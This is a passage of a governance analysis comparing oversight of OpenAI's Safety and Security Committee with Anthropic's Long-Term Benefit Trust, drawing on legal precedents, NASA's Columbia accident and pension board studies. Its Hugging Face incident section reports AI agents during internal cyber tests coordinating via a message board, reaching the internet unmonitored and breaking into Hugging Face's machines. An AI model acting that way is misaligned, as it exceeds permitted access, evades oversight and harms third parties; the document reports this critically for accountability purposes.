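Because the chair does not sit on the Group's board, at least one member of the SSC has not voted on the budgets and launch plans that the committee may have to delay. The separation also leaves the chair with less information, which the observation rights are meant to make up for.

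The chair's rights to receive papers and attend meetings leave some gaps. The right to papers covers what goes to the Group's board, so a report that went only to one of the board's committees might not reach the chair unless he attended that committee. A warning that management never took to the board wouldn't reach him. The right to attend also doesn't expressly include a right to speak.

Under paragraph 16, the Group must have a compensation committee of independent directors. Kolter could attend when it discussed, for example, whether executives' bonuses should depend on launch dates. Banks link risk and pay in a similar way, except that a bank's risk chair could vote against the bonus plan. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that the committee existed.

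### The committee's power and how long it lasts

The SSC has had the power to delay a launch since September 2024, when OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced the committee's present form. Paragraph 11 of the memorandum confirms that it can also require safeguards. It can halt a release even when the model is within the risk thresholds that would normally allow the release.

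Paragraph 9 may go further, because it requires the Group and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, and the word "effective" is ambiguous. It could mean that the Group must obtain the committee's approval before each release, or that the committee's power to halt a release amounts to an approval right in practice. The difference would matter most if the committee lost its quorum, since only a required approval would then hold up a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits the second, weaker reading, because it leaves release decisions to management.

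The chair's observer place is much harder to abolish than a seat created by a board resolution. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Some of the memorandum's other terms, including the Foundation's control of the Group, last only while the Foundation holds a special class of shares, but paragraph 10 has no such condition.

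Paragraph 8, which requires the Group's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety matters, covers the SSC "or any successor committee". Paragraph 10, which covers the chair's rights, doesn't include those words. If the Foundation merged the SSC into a broader risk committee, a court would probably find that those rights passed to the new committee's chair, but OpenAI could argue that they had lapsed.

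### What the agreements leave open

Both states fixed what the chair may see. Neither did much to control who the chair is.

| Question | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the first chair? | Zico Kolter, at closing | Zico Kolter, "initially" |
| Who chooses the next one? | No rule | No rule |
| What qualifications does the chair need? | A seat on the Foundation's board and none on the Group's | The same |
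| How soon must OpenAI fill a vacancy? | No deadline | No deadline |
| Must OpenAI report a change of chair? | No, unless the committee's authority also changes materially | Perhaps, as a significant change in governance |

Without a special rule, the Foundation's board or the committee itself chooses the chair. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, written one year after it. If the whole board chooses, the nine who also direct the company under review can outvote the other two. Altman has only one vote, far less control than he has over the Safety Advisory Group.

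The chair also needs few qualifications. Kolter is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, but the next chair could be someone who has never read a safety evaluation. A hospital's radiation safety officer, by contrast, must meet a regulator's training requirements. Paragraph 10 doesn't exclude the Group's employees or investors unless they are on its board. OpenAI's conflict of interest policy might exclude them, but the company hasn't disclosed the policy's details.

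If the chair fell vacant, nobody would hold the observer's place ex officio, and the memorandum doesn't provide for an acting chair. The committee would still know what the Group's board was doing, because every SSC member except Kolter and Christiano sits on that board. But it would lose the only place that the agreements guarantee to someone who isn't on the board.

The most serious gap may be in the notice rule. If the Foundation replaced Kolter with a more lenient chair, the SSC's authority would not change, so paragraph 11 would not require OpenAI to tell California. The memorandum separately requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, such as a change of control, but a new chair isn't among them. The Delaware Department of Justice secured notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which could include a new chair but doesn't clearly do so.

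The SSC's members have no regular meeting with the state. The California Attorney General can meet members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and senior managers of the Group every quarter. It would be easy to add the SSC's chair to these meetings and to require OpenAI to explain any change of chair. An outgoing chair who had disagreed with management would then have a chance to tell a regulator about it.

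### Who could succeed Kolter

The ban on Group directors limits the choice of successor more than any other rule. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who didn't also sit on the Group's board. If he had left during that summer's security crisis, any fellow director who replaced him would first have had to resign from the Group's board. The vacancy might have been short, since a resignation can take effect the same day, but the successor would have had to give up a vote on the board of one of the world's most valuable companies and become an observer instead.

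The Foundation could also have brought in a new director. That would have taken longer, and the newcomer would have had to learn the job during an investigation.

Christiano's arrival gave the Foundation an eligible successor who already knows the committee's work. But under paragraph 14, at least one Foundation director in addition to the SSC's chair must stay off the Group's board. If Kolter left altogether and Christiano took the chair, that second position would be vacant. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to comply initially but set no deadline for replacing someone who left later.

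### Paul Christiano's place at both boards

Christiano holds almost the same places as Kolter but got them differently. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment in September 2026, it also made him a non-voting observer on the Group's board. The memorandum gives observation rights only to the chair, so Christiano's are personal to him, and OpenAI could withdraw them without breaking paragraph 10.

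Christiano clearly counts as the second Foundation-only director under Delaware's terms, which require at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the Group's board. An observer isn't a member of that board. California's wording is less clear, because paragraph 14 refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. On a strict reading, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, so one of the existing directors would have had to leave the Group's board. It more naturally means whoever is a director when the deadline arrives. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, about seven weeks before the one-year deadline.

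They also call it the bare minimum, and they have a point about the numbers, since two directors out of eleven can't win a vote at the Foundation. But those two can object there to a plan they haven't already approved at the Group, which no other director can reliably do.

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He remains an adviser at CAISI, the government's evaluation center, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This addresses his conflict of interest over OpenAI, but CAISI loses a skilled evaluator's help with every company's models.

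Christiano's views on risk are unusually specific for a company director. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, while stressing that these estimates were subjective. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, welcomed his technical judgment. The Foundation evidently chose Christiano for qualities that an ex officio rule couldn't specify, and if he left, it might not find anyone similar.

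### The delays Kolter described in court

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a business. He described the two formal requests for delay, and many occasions when the committee delayed a model by asking for information before its final review. Not For Private Gain reports that he also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

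The informal delays are more informative than the formal ones. If a request for data can delay a model, releases probably wait for the committee's review, which supports the stronger reading of "approval right". Such delays also suggest that the committee does more than hear a briefing and approve the release.

The absence of pushback is harder to interpret, because management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. To tell which, we would need to know how long the delays lasted, what the organization lost by waiting and whether the extra data changed anything. Two formal requests in the 20 months after the committee took its present form could be many or few, depending on how many models were dangerous enough to justify one. Kolter was under oath, but he was also a director of an organization defending itself against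 the charge that it had abandoned its mission.

Kolter has been chair throughout, so his account describes only how he has used the office. The next chair will have the same right to attend and to read the papers, but might ask for less data.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Warning signs had been building up since May. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

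- On 12 May, an AI agent left a message for other agents on an internal software server. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity at around that time.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the server to communicate. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.
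- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the server out. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier.

It isn't public whether anyone told the SSC about the problems in May and June. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose this and could not establish whether the committee played any part in the decisions before the attack.

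Very likely nobody told the Group's board that the agents had built a message board. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admits that even the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp this or why it mattered. The Group's board therefore almost certainly had no paper on it, and Kolter's rights extend only to what that board receives. He would have learned nothing about it even if he had attended every meeting, and having a vote wouldn't have helped.

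The committee could, however, have known about the conditions that made the attack possible. OpenAI had software that flagged signs of misconduct in models' written reasoning, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The SSC's remit includes safety practices during development, so it could have asked for a list of the tests that ran without monitoring. Whether it did would be better evidence of the quality of its oversight than whether it heard about one strange message in May.

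The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, would not have prevented the incident, because an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The SSC would have had to require safeguards for an internal test. It probably has the authority to do so, because paragraph 9 covers "model development and deployment", but halting a release is the only measure that paragraph 11 spells out.

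After the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC would oversee its review, and that staff were regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and how much they slowed research. OpenAI also began writing clearer rules for when staff must report a misbehaving model and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, on-call teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

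The plan of action specifies which kinds of specialist team should respond, but not when the SSC must be told about an incident. An automatic notice to the chair would fill this gap with little effort. It should be addressed to the office rather than to Kolter personally, so that it still arrives after a change of chair. Whenever the chair is vacant, it should go to a second member.

Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by mid-September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI didn't answer TechCrunch's question about his views. A director overseeing a live investigation has good reasons to keep quiet, so his silence isn't evidence that the committee was passive, but it left the public with only management's version of events. Senator Josh Hawley complained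 in a letter to Altman that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report. He opened an inquiry and called the company's failure to take stronger action during the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Staff and overlapping boards

The strongest criticism of the SSC is that it may lack the capacity to do its job. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the Group. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants, but in September 2026 it still had no chief executive. A part-time chair with full access to the Group's papers may receive hundreds of pages before a meeting and have nobody to help read them.

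*OpenAI Report Card* treats adequate staffing of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a requirement of the memorandum, but the text is slightly weaker. Under paragraph 13, the Group must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the people and resources it reasonably requires, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Foundation therefore has a strong right to demand staff for the committee, but nine of the eleven directors who would settle a dispute also sit on the board of the company that would have to supply the staff.

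A safety engineer on loan from the Group would know the systems but would want a job there to go back to. The committee would do better with two or three analysts whom the Foundation hires and pays, and who stay on when the chair changes. They would also remember why the committee had delayed a model, which a new chair wouldn't learn just by taking the observer's seat.

The overlap between the boards also raises concerns about conflicts of interest. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites trial documents showing that Adam D'Angelo, an SSC member, held shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. None of this shows that a director put money ahead of safety. Still, the rule that keeps the chair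 off the Group's board doesn't apply to the committee's other members, and the chair has one vote among several.

There is a case for having a few shared directors, but it hardly explains having nine out of eleven. Directors who sit on both boards hear about the Group's plans early and can press for changes before a dispute reaches the SSC. A committee entirely of outsiders would depend more on formal briefings.

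OpenAI has not answered these criticisms point by point in public. It came closest when the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, calling him an independent voice and arguing that governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment helps with the overlap and adds expertise, but it doesn't address staffing. Taylor addressed staffing at the trial, before the critics' September report. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he indicated that it didn't, described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had a point about research, since the Foundation doesn't need to duplicate the Group's, but his answer left out the SSC's job of checking it.

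The outside assessors OpenAI brought in that November could supply some of the missing capacity. If Apollo Research, METR and the others sent their findings to the SSC and management at the same time, Kolter would have evidence that didn't pass through the people he is supposed to check.

### The first annual report

The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

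Paragraph 17 of the memorandum also requires the Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain found no such report in September 2026 and expected the first soon, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one since. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so the company might argue that it has until the end of 2026, but a full year has passed since the restructuring closed.

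Paragraph 17 requires the report to demonstrate progress but doesn't mention the SSC, so OpenAI could comply without discussing the committee. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the SSC delayed models, what staff it has and when it learned of the incidents that led up to the Hugging Face attack. It also wants confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive an initial public offering, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. OpenAI could also include how many of the Group's board and committee meetings the SSC's chair attended. Listed companies already publish attendance figures for their directors, and a low number would show that the chair rarely used the observer's place.

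## Seats given to chosen individuals

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware attach rights to an office, the chair of its safety committee, while Anthropic relies on personal appointments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five outsiders with no financial stake in the company, and they elect most of the company's board. No trustee holds a seat by virtue of another job, so when one leaves, the others have to find and choose a successor, which was often slow in the trust's first three years.

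### How the trust chooses its members

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviews, according to Anthropic's announcement of the trust. The trustees elect later members. Terms last one year, but trustees can evidently serve several in a row, since Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, has served from the start.

Anthropic keeps some influence over the choice of trustees. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee, Anthropic wrote that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The company's role could be anything from a formality to an effective veto.

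The 2023 announcement sets no deadline for filling a vacancy and gives no procedure for dismissing a trustee during the year. The other trustees could presumably remove a colleague by declining to re-elect them, which would take twelve months at most. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), this power to end the arrangement is the key difference from OpenAI's structure.

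The full rules may contain more than this. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in early October that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might oblige the trust to pick directors in a particular way.

### How the trustees elect directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value. At first it could elect one of the company's five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. It can also remove the directors it elects.

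The trustees receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But they have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the company's securities filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A trustee worried about a release would have to persuade a director to act, or persuade the other trustees to replace a director.

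### Changes made for the share offering

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, preserves the trust's right to elect a majority of the board. In September, the company merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The single share still elects the same directors and has no expiry date.

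Anthropic's S-1 filing creates one Class F share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees get their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

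If that reading is right, the trust is less independent of management than it looks. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, whom the trust's directors are supposed to oversee. The founders would need the employees' support, but employees who own shares have reasons to want the company to grow quickly.

The founders' power is also personal. It doesn't pass to the next chief executive or president, and it ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. After that, the trust would deal with ordinary shareholders, with no controlling group among them.

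### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people had served as trustees by the end of October 2026. Five had left, and Shah was the only one of the original five who remained.

| Trustee | Main position on joining | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving | |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | September 2023 | Between June 2025 and October 2026 | Not known |
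| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | Between June 2025 and October 2026 | Not known |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a research organisation | September 2023 | December 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | Joined the US AI Safety Institute |
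| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | Joined Anthropic's management |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | June or July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | October 2026 | Still serving | |

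The median time served is seven months. Two recent arrivals lower that figure, but the median for the five who left is also seven months.

The vacancies lasted longer than many of the trustees served. Matheny's seat opened in December 2023 and Christiano's in April 2024, and the trust filled only one of them before January 2026. One seat was empty for at least 21 months, or 25 if Fontaine replaced Christiano and Cuéllar replaced Matheny.

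Over the whole period, the five seats were filled between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on when Bahl and Robinson left, compared with 89% for the personally appointed director in the earlier illustration.

The trust can make appointments more quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs filled one of two open seats, leaving only the vacancy Cuéllar created in August. As the share offering approached, the trustees made three appointments in ten months, after one in the previous two years.

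### The directors they elected

The trust has elected four directors, and one has left.

| Director | Background | Elected | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Serving |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | February 2026 | Serving |
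| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Serving |

Anthropic didn't say who had elected Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trust. By the end of October, the four directors had served a median of about 13 months. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, more than four months after he resigned.

The trust also took a long time to fill some of its seats. It was due to gain a second director in July 2024 and a third that November, but Hastings arrived ten months after the first date and Liddell fifteen months after the second. Unless the company agreed to a later timetable, the trust had less influence in those months than its stock allowed.

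Kreps's resignation ended the majority that trust-appointed directors held on Anthropic's board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's statement of 14 April 2026 that Narasimhan's arrival had given those directors a majority. They then held four of seven seats, after more than two and a half years without a majority. When Kreps left the following month, they held three of six, and loops notes that the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. The securities filing promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, a count that includes empty ones.

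### Departures caused by another job

At least three of the five trustees who left did so because of another job, and Kreps may be a fourth. He may have resigned over a conflict of interest, as loops guesses. This is plausible because IBM, which sells its own AI products, had agreed in December 2025 to buy Confluent.

An ex officio rule would have affected each case differently. If Matheny's seat had belonged to the head of RAND, he couldn't have given it up without leaving RAND or persuading the trust to change its rules, and his successor would have inherited the same conflict of interest. The seat would have stayed filled, but its holder might have had to stand aside whenever RAND worked on a policy that affected Anthropic.

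The rule would have worked better in Christiano's case. If his seat had belonged to the head of the Alignment Research Center, the next head could have taken it as soon as he left for government. Instead, the seat stayed empty for at least 14 months. But whenever the center's leaders chose a new head, they would also have been choosing a trustee, perhaps without thinking about Anthropic at all.

Robinson's case supports appointing trustees as individuals. He became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism in early 2024 but remained a trustee until at least June 2025. If his seat had been tied to his interim post at Effective Ventures, he would have lost it when he left that post, for a reason unrelated to the trust.

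Cuéllar, one of the trustees who chose Anthropic's directors, left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. A seat reserved for the head of the Carnegie Endowment would have passed to his successor there without a search, but it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from recruiting him. The usual remedy is a waiting period. If trustees couldn't work for Anthropic until a year or two after leaving, they would have less reason to please its management while they served.

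Reserving a seat on Anthropic's board for Confluent's chief executive would have been the worst of these arrangements. Once IBM owned Confluent, it could have chosen one of Anthropic's directors by appointing Confluent's chief executive.

### Staggered terms

Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms after the founders' Class F share is gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on Anthropic's filing, describes three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. With seven seats, the groups would have two, two and three members, so a single election could replace at most three directors, one short of a majority.

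Staggered elections protect a board from a sudden takeover, which suits a company that worries about its technology falling into the wrong hands, but they protect complacent directors just as well. Most large American companies have moved to electing every director annually because that makes boards more responsive to shareholders. The trust should at least be able to remove its own directors between elections.

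Staggering terms also doesn't prevent early departures, which were the trust's main problem. Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar all left within a year of joining. Longer terms wouldn't have kept them, but might discourage candidates who expect to change jobs soon.

### Successors chosen by the remaining members

When trustees elect their own successors, neither investors nor management can directly appoint a friend, and the people choosing know the work. But they may choose people like themselves. A group that trusts the company too readily may reject a more suspicious candidate as difficult, and each such rejection makes the next one more likely.

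Anthropic's trustees haven't elected successors with the same professional backgrounds as their own. Three of the original five came from global health or charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The four people elected since were two heads of foreign policy institutes, an economist and a physicist. But all four had similar standing, having led large or prestigious institutions. People with such careers may be good at questioning executives, but they may also share a habit of settling disagreements quietly.

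Vacancies make the problem worse by giving the remaining members more influence. After Christiano left, Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees, so any two of them would have made a majority. If all the trustees left at once, nobody would remain to elect successors, and the company would need another rule for choosing them. A company could reduce both risks by letting an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, fill any seat that stays empty for more than six months.

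### A required field of expertise

A rule can also reserve a seat for a particular skill, as one nuclear plant's rule did for radiation protection. Anthropic's rule is looser. The company says its trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its securities filing lists the same fields, but no seat appears to be reserved for any one of them. Since Christiano left in 2024, the trust doesn't seem to have had a trustee who made a career in AI safety research. Stubbs uses AI in his work and has written about whether AI-assisted research can be reproduced, which is relevant but a different subject. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the list of trustees supports his view.

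A strict requirement for AI safety expertise would have fixed this, but the seat would have stayed empty longer. Many AI safety specialists work for a developer, own shares in one, depend on a funder with ties to one, or evaluate models for a government. Any of these could disqualify them, because trustees must be independent of Anthropic. Someone would also have to decide who counts as an expert. The trustees could stretch the definition to fit a candidate they already like, while leaving the decision to a regulator would make each appointment take longer.

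### Is choosing individuals worth the delay?

Bernanke's appointment is a good argument for choosing individuals, since many of the best candidates are valuable because of offices they no longer hold. A seat reserved for the chair of the Federal Reserve would be unworkable, because a serving central banker could not reasonably help choose a private company's directors. But the trust could recruit a former chair who had led the central bank through a financial crisis, the experience Shah emphasized when Anthropic announced the appointment.

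Personal appointments also protect seats from reorganizations by management. A reorganization at OpenAI could put in doubt a committee seat tied to its head of preparedness, but Anthropic's executives can't abolish a trustee's position by reorganizing a department.

However, the trust depends on very few people. At the end of October 2026, Shah was the only trustee who had served for more than 17 months. If he left, no trustee would have first-hand knowledge of how the trust chose Kreps or Hastings. The board's safety and risk committee had two members, Liddell and Narasimhan, so one resignation would leave a single director to do its work. Specialists are also scarce enough that Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

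The long searches are easier to fix. The trustees could keep a short list of reserve candidates who had already disclosed their investments and other jobs, and elect one within weeks of a resignation. They would have to check the list every few months, because people qualified to oversee an AI company tend to get other offers.

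## Why the seat does not settle how its holder judges

Company law treats directors alike however they joined the board. A head of preparedness who holds a seat ex officio owes the corporation the same duties as an outside researcher the board chose by name, and each must exercise independent judgement. Two holders of the same seat can therefore vote in opposite ways on the same evidence. Either may also come under pressure from an employer or a second job.

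### The duty to decide for oneself

In Delaware the board manages the corporation, and directors can't promise their votes to somebody else. In 1956 the state's Court of Chancery refused to uphold an agreement among an oil company's shareholders because it would have bound the directors they chose to vote as the group decided, or as an arbitrator decided if the group deadlocked. The same reasoning applies to a seat that comes with a job. A chief executive can give the head of preparedness orders about the rest of the job, but an order to vote for a release has no legal force.

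A predecessor has even less control over the vote. Suppose the last head of preparedness told staff that the committee would never approve a model without two weeks of outside testing. The successor may agree and follow that rule, but has to decide on the evidence available at the time. If the directors want the rule to continue after the person who proposed it leaves, they have to adopt it as a board.

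Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, which covers the directors of Google DeepMind's British company, requires directors to exercise independent judgment, with two exceptions. They may follow an agreement that the company has properly made, even if it restricts their future choices, and they may act as the company's constitution authorizes. Delaware moved in the same direction in 2024, when it let corporations promise their shareholders not to take certain actions without approval. The OpenAI Foundation is a shareholder in OpenAI Group, so the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right looks like a promise of this kind. In both places the company can bind itself, but a person who appoints someone to a seat can't dictate how the appointee judges.

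Courts look much harder at how directors decide than at what they decide. If directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, a Delaware judge will normally leave their decision alone. But courts do require a minimum of oversight. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, on the claim that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's directors might face a similar claim if they never asked about safety, but probably wouldn't if they asked, listened and then approved a risky model.

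### What a rule can settle in advance

A company can limit what its directors consider without dictating their votes. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, for example, the Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, so they cannot defend a release on the ground that a delay would cost money. But directors who follow this rule can still disagree, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. One director can argue that a delay would postpone those benefits or let a less careful rival get ahead, while another can argue that the mission requires the model to wait.

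Rules about evidence probably influence a member's judgment more than the seat does. Before each release, a board could require the committee to see particular test results, a list of the tests that ran without monitoring, and any objections from the staff who ran them. The board could also set the burden of proof. Thin evidence favors release if someone has to show that the model is dangerous to stop it, but favors waiting if management has to show that the model is safe enough. A recusal rule can exclude members with a stake in the decision, and a duty to give written reasons lets the next holder of the seat see why the committee voted as it did.

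Some disagreements would remain even then, because committee members can differ in how soon they expect AI research to be automated. Managers might want to keep running a model whose monitoring has a known gap, and promise to close the gap within six months. Christiano thinks the full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. He believes that once it happens, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. A committee member who expects automation within months would find the managers' promise alarming, while one who expects it in several years might accept it. If members wrote down their reasons, their successors could at least see that the vote depended on a forecast.

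### The silence of NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During its launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing.

Safety representatives attended the meetings where NASA discussed the foam, including those of the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. They went along with the analysis instead of questioning it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The investigators expected safety staff to be deeply involved at every level of shuttle management, but found that they hadn't spoken up and so hadn't provided the checks and balances that were their job.

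Several engineers were worried enough to want the military to take pictures of the wing. Managers decided against it on 22 January, and the engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", a phrase most of them couldn't define. To get the pictures, they had to show the damage that the pictures were meant to help them judge. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

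Two days later a manager summarized the engineers' analysis for the Mission Management Team. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty". The engineers had used a computer tool on debris 400 times larger than the standard debris in its database. Nobody at the meeting asked a technical question or called for the minority view. Asking how far to trust the tool would have been well within a safety representative's job, and the answer might have reopened the request for pictures.

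The safety staff had been weak for many years. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created a headquarters office that July but didn't give its head direct authority, and safety work elsewhere still depended on other programs for money. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003. One of its members, Major General John Barry, spoke of "a silent safety program with echoes of Challenger", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

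Schedule pressure at NASA made objections harder to raise. Headquarters had sent spaceflight managers a screensaver that counted down to a space station deadline in February 2004.

Columbia is only one accident, and the investigators studied it because it ended badly. Nobody has counted the meetings at which safety staff kept quiet and the shuttle landed safely, but there must have been many, because debris had struck the shuttle on every flight. For years, keeping quiet had looked like sound judgement. A safety officer at an AI developer could be in a similar position after several releases with no visible harm, because each success makes the next objection harder to raise, even if the evidence about the next model is no better.

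### State officials on pension boards

Board members' outside interests are easier to measure than their silence. Many American public pension boards include state treasurers, comptrollers and other officials who sit by virtue of their office, alongside appointed officials, plan members and people from outside government. *Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2018) compares how well differently composed boards chose private equity investments, a broad class that includes buyouts, venture capital and real estate funds.

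In a 2019 presentation, Andonov and colleagues reported a sample of 13,559 investments by 212 pension funds between 1990 and 2011. Each investment has a clear starting year, so they could match it to the board that made it. They then used regression to estimate how returns varied with the share of board seats each type of trustee held, adjusting for the size of the pension fund and its board, the year of the investment, and other factors. They measured success by the net internal rate of return, roughly the annual return after fees.

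The table combines the effects in the published paper with the average seat shares from Andonov and colleagues' 2016 draft, which used a slightly smaller sample.

| Type of trustee | Average share of seats | Change in annual return for each extra 10% of seats |
|---|---|---|
| State officials who sit by office | 25.4% | −0.5 percentage points |
| State officials appointed by another official | 7.6% | −0.9 points |
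| Plan members elected by other members | 27.0% | −0.2 to −0.4 points |
| Plan members appointed to the board | 11.6% | Comparison group |
| Members of the public, nearly all appointed | 25.5% | No clear difference |

The average board had 9.3 members, so 10% of the seats is roughly one seat. Giving that seat to the state treasurer instead of an appointed plan member was associated with an annual return about half a percentage point lower, a noticeable difference given the average return of 10.4%.

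The officials might not have caused the poor returns. States that put many politicians on their boards might have fewer good investors to choose from, but Andonov and colleagues found that company pension funds, foundations and endowments did no worse in those states than elsewhere. Poor returns might also have led some states to change their boards, but the pattern held among the 173 funds in the draft that kept the same board structure throughout. Most states had set their board structures long before private equity became important. These checks make it plausible that the officials caused the poor returns, but they don't prove it, because nobody assigned trustees to boards at random.

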